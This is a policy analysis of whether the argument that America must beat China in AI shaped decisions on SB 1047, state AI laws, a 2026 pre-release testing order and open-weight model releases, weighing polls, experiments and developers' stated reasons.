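Companies used the argument against other kinds of technology law before they used it against AI safety rules. In 2021 House members proposed a package of bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a paper on the dangers to national security. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, the lobbyists argued that the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not foreign ones, could force American companies to share data with foreign entities, and would undermine American leadership in technology. Former senior defence officials then sent a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

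In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the same argument against a federal privacy bill, saying the bill could hold American companies back in a "global race with China to lead the world in AI".

Neither the privacy bill nor the main antitrust bills became law. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists the race among opponents' key arguments, but this does not show that the argument caused the bills to fail. Another serious problem for the privacy bill was that it would have overridden many state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it gave Californians less protection than they already had.

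The comparison with China was also weak. AI Now points out that China had been adding data protection rules and tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* records a speaker at the later Senate hearings on AI warning against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of regulation could thus cite China either as a competitor without rules or as a country whose rules Americans should not copy.

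### Three decisions compared

The table asks the same questions about three American decisions.

| | California's SB 1047 | Overriding state AI laws | Federal testing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who invoked China?** | Opponents of the bill, including a campaign that Andreessen Horowitz funded | Industry groups, Senator Ted Cruz and Trump | Sacks, according to press reports |
| **Did the people deciding repeat it?** | The governor did not in his veto message | Senators on both sides spoke of beating China, and Trump used the race to justify his order | Trump did, on the day he postponed the signing |
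| **What happened?** | The governor vetoed the bill | The Senate removed a moratorium on state laws, but Trump later ordered a campaign against them | Trump signed 12 days late, with a review period of 30 days in place of 90 |
| **What else could explain it?** | Objections to the bill's design, and the industry's importance to California | States' rights and child safety in the Senate, and Trump's existing views in the White House | Trump's dislike of regulation, disputes between agencies, and bargaining by companies |

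### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some opponents raised an objection that does not depend on competition with a rival. They said the bill would discourage companies from publishing open weights, because a developer might be held responsible for what other people did with a modified copy.

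Others did cite China. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Both houses of the legislature still passed the bill in August 2024.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He had reason to fear losing those companies, but they could move to another state, such as Texas, more easily than to China.

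Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, a criterion much like the one he had criticised. So the burden on companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested. But there is still no sign that concern about China influenced the veto. DeepSeek released R1 between the two decisions, and warnings about Chinese AI became much more prominent. If such warnings had led him to veto the first bill, they should have given him at least as much reason to veto SB 53.

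### State AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in its letter to the White House two months earlier. The head of the American Edge Project has argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

Senators from both parties were already talking about the race. Abiri records that at a hearing that May, Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". But they took opposite sides on the moratorium. Cruz led the effort to get it through the Senate and tied it to federal money for broadband. Cantwell worked with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

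That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz and Blackburn had negotiated a compromise, a five-year moratorium that exempted some laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support. The moratorium's supporters then gave up, and Cruz voted to remove it. Still, it failed even though nearly all senators wanted to beat China.

Among its opponents, Blackburn wanted to protect children online and keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians, and many Republican governors did not want Washington to take away their states' powers. They could hold these views and still believe there was a race, if they doubted that state laws would make the country lose it or thought that some things mattered more.

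In November Trump again pressed for a single federal standard to replace the states' rules, writing that China would easily catch up without one. When supporters in Congress failed to attach such a measure to the annual defence bill, he signed an executive order on 11 December. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and make some broadband money conditional on states not having them.

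The argument therefore did better in the White House than in the Senate, but Trump needed much less persuading. His Action Plan in July had already proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. The December order also cited the difficulty start-ups face in complying with 50 sets of rules, and Trump objected that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. Both reasons would have appealed to him even without competition from China.

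Trump also achieved less than the moratorium would have. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to convince judges, and a general federal ban on such laws still requires Congress. The argument may have had no effect on either outcome, since each decision-maker did roughly what their other commitments would predict. If it did have an effect, it probably helped Trump justify going ahead after Congress had refused.

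### The order on testing before release

The decision behind Trump's 2026 order on pre-release testing can be followed much more closely, because a draft leaked and reporters covered the final days. The order had its origins in Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model.

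The draft order was mostly about defending government computers, and its provisions for AI developers were voluntary. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which depended on the National Security Agency's (NSA) classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days. After that, "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure would get the model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before its public release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and calls the draft about as mild a response to the risks as a government could make.

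Many news reports described the 90 days as a wait before public release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes draft wording that puts the 90 days before release to the trusted partners, so a participating company might have kept the public waiting longer. That delay is a real drawback, and Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that someone could sincerely think it too serious. They also question whether government testers could keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

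### The calls before the signing

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to the signing of an order on 21 May. Trump called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he added, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

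Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, he attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Politico reported that he then called Trump on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which summarizes the Politico report, Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a later government could make the voluntary process compulsory.

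Accounts of the other calls conflict. The Washington Post reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump not to sign. Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* that all three spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's account false and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The companies were also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary tests.

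The sequence of events suggests that the China argument influenced Trump. He was about to sign the order when Sacks, an adviser, reportedly warned him about China, and within hours he cancelled the signing and gave China as his reason. The evidence of influence is much weaker in the other two cases. But Sacks raised several objections, and nobody outside the conversation knows which of them persuaded Trump. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may have changed Trump's mind by telling him that the order was regulation, and Trump may have cited China because it sounded best in public.

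The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also quarreled over which of them would run the tests, and some people in the industry asked why the Treasury had a leading role in cybersecurity. Most of the reporting relies on unnamed officials who took sides in these disputes. One told Axios that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space", which is a reason to be careful with their claims about Sacks.

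### What the delay changed

Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. A comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable difference, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies consult.

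*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, in Axios, cites a source who credits Sacks with shortening the period, keeping the process voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. The source also says that he and a White House economic official pushed for the language against licensing. But the May draft already contained the last three provisions, so at most Sacks defended them against people who wanted something stricter. Even the 30-day period may owe as much to ordinary bargaining as to arguments about China, because companies had been pushing for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

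The shorter period would matter little in a race to AGI, even though 90 days is, by Amodei's figures, a large part of the American lead over Chinese models. A developer can continue its research while the government examines a finished model, and only its customers have to wait. In a race for customers, a company could lose sales during those 90 days, but more likely to an American competitor that skipped the voluntary tests than to a Chinese one.

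Supporters of the order also believed in the race, so, as in the Senate, people who agreed about China still disagreed about what to do. Bessent, who reportedly wanted Trump to sign, had written that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. The signed order presents better cybersecurity as a contribution to "global AI dominance", and Anthropic welcomed it as a step towards strengthening American leadership.

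The argument may have had more influence before any lobbying began. The May draft opened by crediting America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and it disclaimed any power to require a licence. A former official told CyberScoop that the administration's early rhetoric against guardrails had left it with few options. If officials never seriously considered compulsory tests because they assumed that such tests would help China, lobbyists would not have needed to argue against them. Such influence could be large, but it leaves few traces, and a general dislike of regulation would produce the same draft.

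The government's role kept growing after June. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence". Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the testing system as de facto licensing, much as Sacks had feared. Trump was still accusing critics of AI of pleasing China that September, even as the government's role grew.

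The testing order is the best evidence among these decisions that the argument had influence, but the effect was small. Sacks's call probably delayed the order by 12 days and may have helped to shorten a voluntary review by 60 days. The evidence is weaker in the fight over state laws, because Trump adopted the argument but had wanted the policy anyway. It is weakest for SB 1047, which would have created the country's first testing requirement for powerful models. If the argument had caused the veto, that would have been a far bigger effect, but the record shows only that people made the argument and doesn't tie the veto to China.

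## Experiments and polls: does the argument persuade the public?

Companies have made the race argument to voters as well as to officials, in television advertisements and in the campaign against SB 1047. There is little evidence that it persuades voters, though the sponsors must have expected it to. In the most direct experiment, from 2018, a message about staying ahead of China had no measurable effect. Polls since then show that most Americans like the idea of leading in AI and that most also want safety rules. When asked to choose between the two, their answers depend a good deal on how the pollster describes the choice.

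### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov ran for them from 6 to 14 June 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. About a quarter of the respondents, the control group, read nothing else. Zhang and Dafoe gave each of the others one of three further messages at random:

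- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official warned of China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risks message said that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with catastrophic accidents as a possible result. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
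- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, but followed it with Stephen Hawking's hope that people could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

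| Message | Agree: invest more in military AI | Disagree: invest more in military AI | Agree: cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalist message is the closest of the three to the race argument, and it did not increase support for military AI. The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risks message lowered that support.

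Zhang and Dafoe put the drop at 27%, which is the relative fall in the average score, not a fall in percentage points. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the average was about 0.61 in the control group and about 0.45 among those who read the message. The share of people who agreed was only three percentage points lower, while the share who disagreed was six points higher. Their summary describes the effect better, saying that the message "slightly decreases" support.

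Even this small effect may be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any real effect, six independent comparisons would still have about a one in four chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Oddly, the common-humanity message had no effect, even though it contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents. The difference was due either to Musk's remark about world war or to chance.

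The failure of the nationalist message is also weaker evidence than it looks. The control group had already read that there was an arms race with China, so the experiment shows only that a further argument for winning it added little. Any effect of merely mentioning a race would have appeared in every group. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending, years before ChatGPT, so their results may not apply to safety rules or open models.

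They also found that support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people supported both and did not see a conflict until someone pointed it out, which helps to explain the later polls.

### Newer experiments on China

No published experiment seems to have tested today's version of the argument, for example by telling a random half of respondents that China will win unless Congress drops a rule, and then asking everyone about the rule. There also seems to be no published experiment that tests the argument when it is used to justify open models or AI in public agencies.

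The closest recent experiments are about China in general. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about the threat from China made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy to a similar degree, regardless of who delivered them. A preregistered experiment in *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* likewise found that such messages increased support for hawkish policies. The messages also heightened resentment of Asian Americans, which gives some support to McInerney's concern about older racial fears.

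So talk of a Chinese threat can change opinions. But a hawkish voter need not want fewer rules for American AI companies.

Focus groups held in July and August 2026 give a hint of how this works. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how liberals and conservatives in these groups reacted to messages about AI risk. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, which is roughly the race argument. Yet most of these men favoured a binding international agreement, which would address that worry while still regulating AI.

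These focus groups were small and had no control group, so the result may not hold for conservatives in general. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The focus group and poll results are compatible if people like restricting China more than they like the idea of coordination.

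The Chinese public might not object to rules either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is evidence against the idea that only Westerners want limits, though it doesn't show what the Chinese government would agree to.

### How many Americans care about leading?

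Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

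RAND had reported much more public enthusiasm the year before. In March and April 2025, it asked 2,000 adults how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use", on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) answers "a resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a must-win contest.

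The difference is mostly in how the two organisations add up the answers. RAND's 72% includes everyone who chose 6 or more, and a person who gives leadership a 6 out of 10 probably doesn't think it is crucial. Only 37% chose 10. The 9s and 10s together make up about 45%, very close to Pew's 43%. The scales don't match exactly and the surveys were more than a year apart, but they could easily be measuring the same opinion.

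RAND's claim that the public and the White House were "in sync" also left out the public's support for oversight. The same people had rated the importance of having someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 48% gave this a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6, so oversight scored higher than leadership. When asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, more than half of those who picked a listed arrangement chose a multinational or a public-private partnership.

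Sargent and colleagues also found that people who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to trust the US government or private American firms. They were no more likely to say that oversight was unnecessary. This is only a correlation, but if fear of China generally turned people against regulation, one would expect the more concerned respondents to reject oversight more often.

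Many Americans believe that their country is already behind. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although specialists such as Chan and Graylin put American models ahead. Zhang and Dafoe had already found a similar pattern in 2018, when 53% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, against 46% for American research. Politicians who warn of falling behind are telling many voters what they already think, which may be one reason the warning has so little effect.

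### What people choose when leading has a price

A 2025 Gallup survey found strong support for both US leadership in AI and safety rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's successor to the national AI commission. It exists to help the United States compete, so it is unlikely to have slanted the survey towards caution.

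These answers are consistent. A question about importance measures whether people like a goal when they don't have to give anything up for it, and most people like their country to be ahead. Trade-off questions measure how much of something else they would sacrifice. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 65% of voters called preserving the lead over China a worthwhile goal, and 62% wanted strict rules even if innovation suffered somewhat.

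Poll answers depend heavily on which downside the pollster mentions. In *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research firm Public First, more Americans chose staying at the frontier than chose caution. About a month later, the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path", got the opposite result in a poll that TIME published. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) set competition with other countries against help for workers. The table compares the choices each poll offered.

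| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, published May 2024, US adults | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Develop AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems | 35% to 43% |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024, 1,040 people | Use the American advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, with safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
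| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 voters | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, "even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, for innovation and competitiveness, even if risk increases | 62% to 20% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026, 6,594 people | Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits company profits | Help companies outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US" | 58% to 20% |
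| Balara, May 2026, 1,002 voters | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |

The two polls from 2024 are the most useful to compare, because opinion is unlikely to have reversed in a month. Public First told people that caution might give China the lead and didn't mention any danger in moving fast. The AI Policy Institute assumed that the United States could use its lead to stop everyone, so its respondents could choose safety and still keep China from winning. In another question, it said a "careful controlled approach" would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred that approach to speed, but someone who cared only about national security might have chosen it too.

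Blue Rose, which also tests how well messages raise support for Democrats, loaded its question in a different way. Respondents could not choose both to compete with other countries and to help workers, and the option to compete included job losses. The 58% to 20% result reflects opinions about jobs more than opinions about the race.

A sponsor can also make caution look popular by offering a weak alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails, while 6% preferred no regulation. Few people in Washington openly argue for no regulation, and even OpenAI asked for a national framework in place of state laws. This question can't show whether voters would prefer a national framework or state laws.

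Some polls measure support for each goal separately instead of asking people to choose between them. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reported one such poll for Semafor, commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. Protecting copyright and putting guardrails on AI were both more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. This is awkward for OpenAI's claim that the race requires free access to copyrighted works. But a voter can support all three positions, and the coalition's members have as much at stake in copyright as OpenAI does.

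Across these polls, respondents favor caution by a smaller margin when the question mentions China. This is consistent with the race argument persuading some people, but the questions differ in too many other ways to measure its effect.

The best recent test of the trade-off is a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans, too, were more likely to take this side than the other. Public First asked about nearly the same downside but got a different result.

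One possible reason is that people grew more worried about AI in two years. In Change Research's February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters, 70% expected AI to change their lives noticeably within five years, and more expected a change for the worse (43%) than for the better (25%). The wording may also matter. "Potentially" ceding the lead sounds milder than "letting" China take it, and rules may sound more concrete than responsible development. A pollster could cheaply test the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

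### Weapons and open models

Rivalry seems to affect people's views most when the question is about military AI. In a Gallup survey, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. That 14-point rise is far larger than any effect in Zhang and Dafoe's own experiment. They also cite a 2018 Brookings survey with a similar pattern.

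This makes sense, because a weapon's value depends on what an enemy has. The claim that worked on Gallup's respondents was that a rival already had the weapon, not that one might get ahead. Their support for matching an enemy doesn't show that they would support going first or using AI in a benefits office.

Mentioning China may even hurt the case for open models. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Republicans were the more supportive party, at 73%. In the Public First survey, 64% wanted the government to ban exports of advanced AI technology to hostile governments. Probably few respondents were thinking of downloadable weights, but as CDT pointed out, a ban on exporting open weights amounts to a ban on publishing them. Voters who want to keep American AI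 away from China would be hard to persuade that the US can beat China by releasing models that China can download.

### What officials respond to

The race argument is aimed mainly at officials, and there is one good experiment on them. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes how, in late 2021, two political scientists working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each office an email containing a story, expert information, or only a description of the think tank. The stories and the information each came in two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics.

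*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports on an experiment with emails to legislators. Emails with stories increased engagement by 34% over a plain email, and those with expert information increased it by 28%. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error. Emails about competition and emails about ethics did equally well, and the result was the same in both parties. If legislators found China uniquely compelling, the competition emails should have done better.

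But Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance. A legislator may click on a story about China out of curiosity and still vote for an AI safety bill. The experiment shows that competition with China and a wrongful arrest draw attention equally well.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain much of the change. Support rose despite years of warnings about China, but officials at this level have little to do with foreign competition, and most of them did not expect to make decisions about AI soon.

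Polls of the public are even weaker evidence of why presidents and senators decide as they do. Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in the same year that Gallup found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules. Politicians can ignore such a preference while few people vote on it. Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other in the past year. When Trump postponed his order on testing in 2026, the opinion that mattered was that of the few people who could reach him.

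Public opinion might still matter indirectly, if officials believe that voters will punish them for losing to China. Poll sponsors try to influence such beliefs, which is presumably why the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters in competitive Senate and House races. To test whether the argument itself persuades officials, researchers would need to ask them about a real decision before and after they heard it, and few officials would agree to that.

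## What happened to open models

Developers usually explained their release decisions, so the record of releases is better evidence than polls and experiments, which cannot show whether the race argument led anyone to publish a model. Chinese developers have steadily published strong open-weight models since 2024, while American developers have moved both toward and away from open releases. Most of the reasons they gave were about customers and costs.

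### The releases

The table lists the main releases and retreats. The Chinese founders' reasons come from interviews quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a survey of motives from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a release by the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Amazon (2026) explains its own model, Ergo.

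| Date | Developer and model | Weights | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral (France), Large | Closed | Sales would pay for research |
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Open | Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed models, and selling access was not its business |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Secrecy protects a company only for a while, and publishing earns respect |
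| April 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | Open | Free models create demand for its cloud service |
| July 2025, July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 and K3 | Open, K3 under a custom licence | A mix of belief and market strategy, its founder said of K2 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Open | Users can run and adapt the models cheaply, and the world will build on American technology |
| December 2025, October 2026 | Mistral, Large 3 and Large 4 | Open | Openness gives developers more power over the technology, the company said of Large 3 |
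| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Closed at first | Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2025 that new safety risks called for care |
| August 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Open, after a two-week delay | Z.ai gave cybersecurity risk as the reason for the delay |
| December 2026 | Amazon, Ergo | Open | Customers want control of their AI |

The clearest case of the race argument accompanying a release is gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019. The company wrote that open models made in the United States would help to expand "democratic AI rails". But it had decided to publish before the White House asked for open models in its Action Plan, which appeared in July, two weeks before the release. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and two months later he announced that an open-weight model was coming.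 Chinese competition probably did prompt OpenAI to change course, but it did so through a product that developers liked and didn't depend on anyone warning OpenAI about China.

Meta, by contrast, became less open. In November 2024 Nick Clegg argued that the world's open-source standard should be American. Eight months later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and the company kept its next leading model closed. It later published a version called Muse Spark Open, which scored 56.6 on a coding test in Amazon's comparison, against 77.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Talk of a race with China had grown louder over this period, so if the race argument had been Meta's main reason for publishing Llama, the company should have become more open.

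In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a paid service for adapting other developers' open-weight models. Customers could choose Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

### How much people use them

Chinese models lead on the usual measures of open-model use, though each of these leaves a lot out.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. They reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are the simplest measure of use but a poor one, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while another company's test software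 downloads the same file every night.

Developers show a bit more commitment to a model when they adapt it to make a new one, called a derivative. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Qwen has over 200,000 derivatives on the repository Hugging Face, and that about 40% of new language model derivatives there start from Qwen. Many of these will be abandoned experiments, but the count may also leave out versions that companies adapt for their own use, since they have no reason to upload them.

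OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, measures actual use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in their best weeks by late 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year. The share has probably risen since. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. But developers go to OpenRouter to compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from a provider such as OpenAI or run a model such as Qwen on their own servers.

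Bot Mutiny gives figures for three companies that the House investigators examined in detail. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, which became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to non-trivial use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing for one. The chairmen chose these companies as illustrations, so the examples show how American firms use Chinese models but not how many do.

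China may earn little money when American companies use its open models. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb ran the models on computers in the United States. Any gain for China from such companies must come later, through influence or through services they buy.

### Why Chinese companies publish

Kotasthane and colleagues consider five explanations for China's open models: low training costs, national prestige, pressure on American companies' prices, cheap capital, and sales of cloud services and equipment. They think all five contribute. Their evidence is strongest for a simpler commercial reason common to several of these, that publishing models helps a company that is behind.

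In March 2024, before Moonshot had published anything important, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead". After Moonshot released K2 the next year, he said that openness did not improve the base model but could help find customers to build on it. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, puts it more bluntly: "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." The same reasoning fits Meta in 2024, which was behind OpenAI but faced no restrictions on buying chips.

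Low cost is a weaker explanation for open releases than it was. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, but that figure covers only the reasoning stage and excludes the several million dollars already spent on the base model. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, and being able to afford that does not explain why a company would give the model away.

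Chinese companies also receive state support. Provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cost of cloud computing for training, and the House chairmen say state funds and shareholders help leading developers sustain heavy losses. This support helps explain how the companies survive while earning little from their models, but not why they publish them, since a subsidised company could also sell access to a closed model at a low price. Subsidies may have had an indirect effect by keeping hundreds of developers in business, which pushed prices towards zero.

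Chip shortages were probably not the main reason Chinese companies released open models, though many people think they were. Their argument is that these companies cannot buy enough chips to serve a large number of users, so they publish the weights and let others run the models. Kotasthane and colleagues disagree, citing reports of idle capacity in Chinese data centres. They also note that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company, publishes the most. The Alibaba example is not decisive, because the company has kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Export controls seem to have done more to make Chinese models efficient than to make them open.

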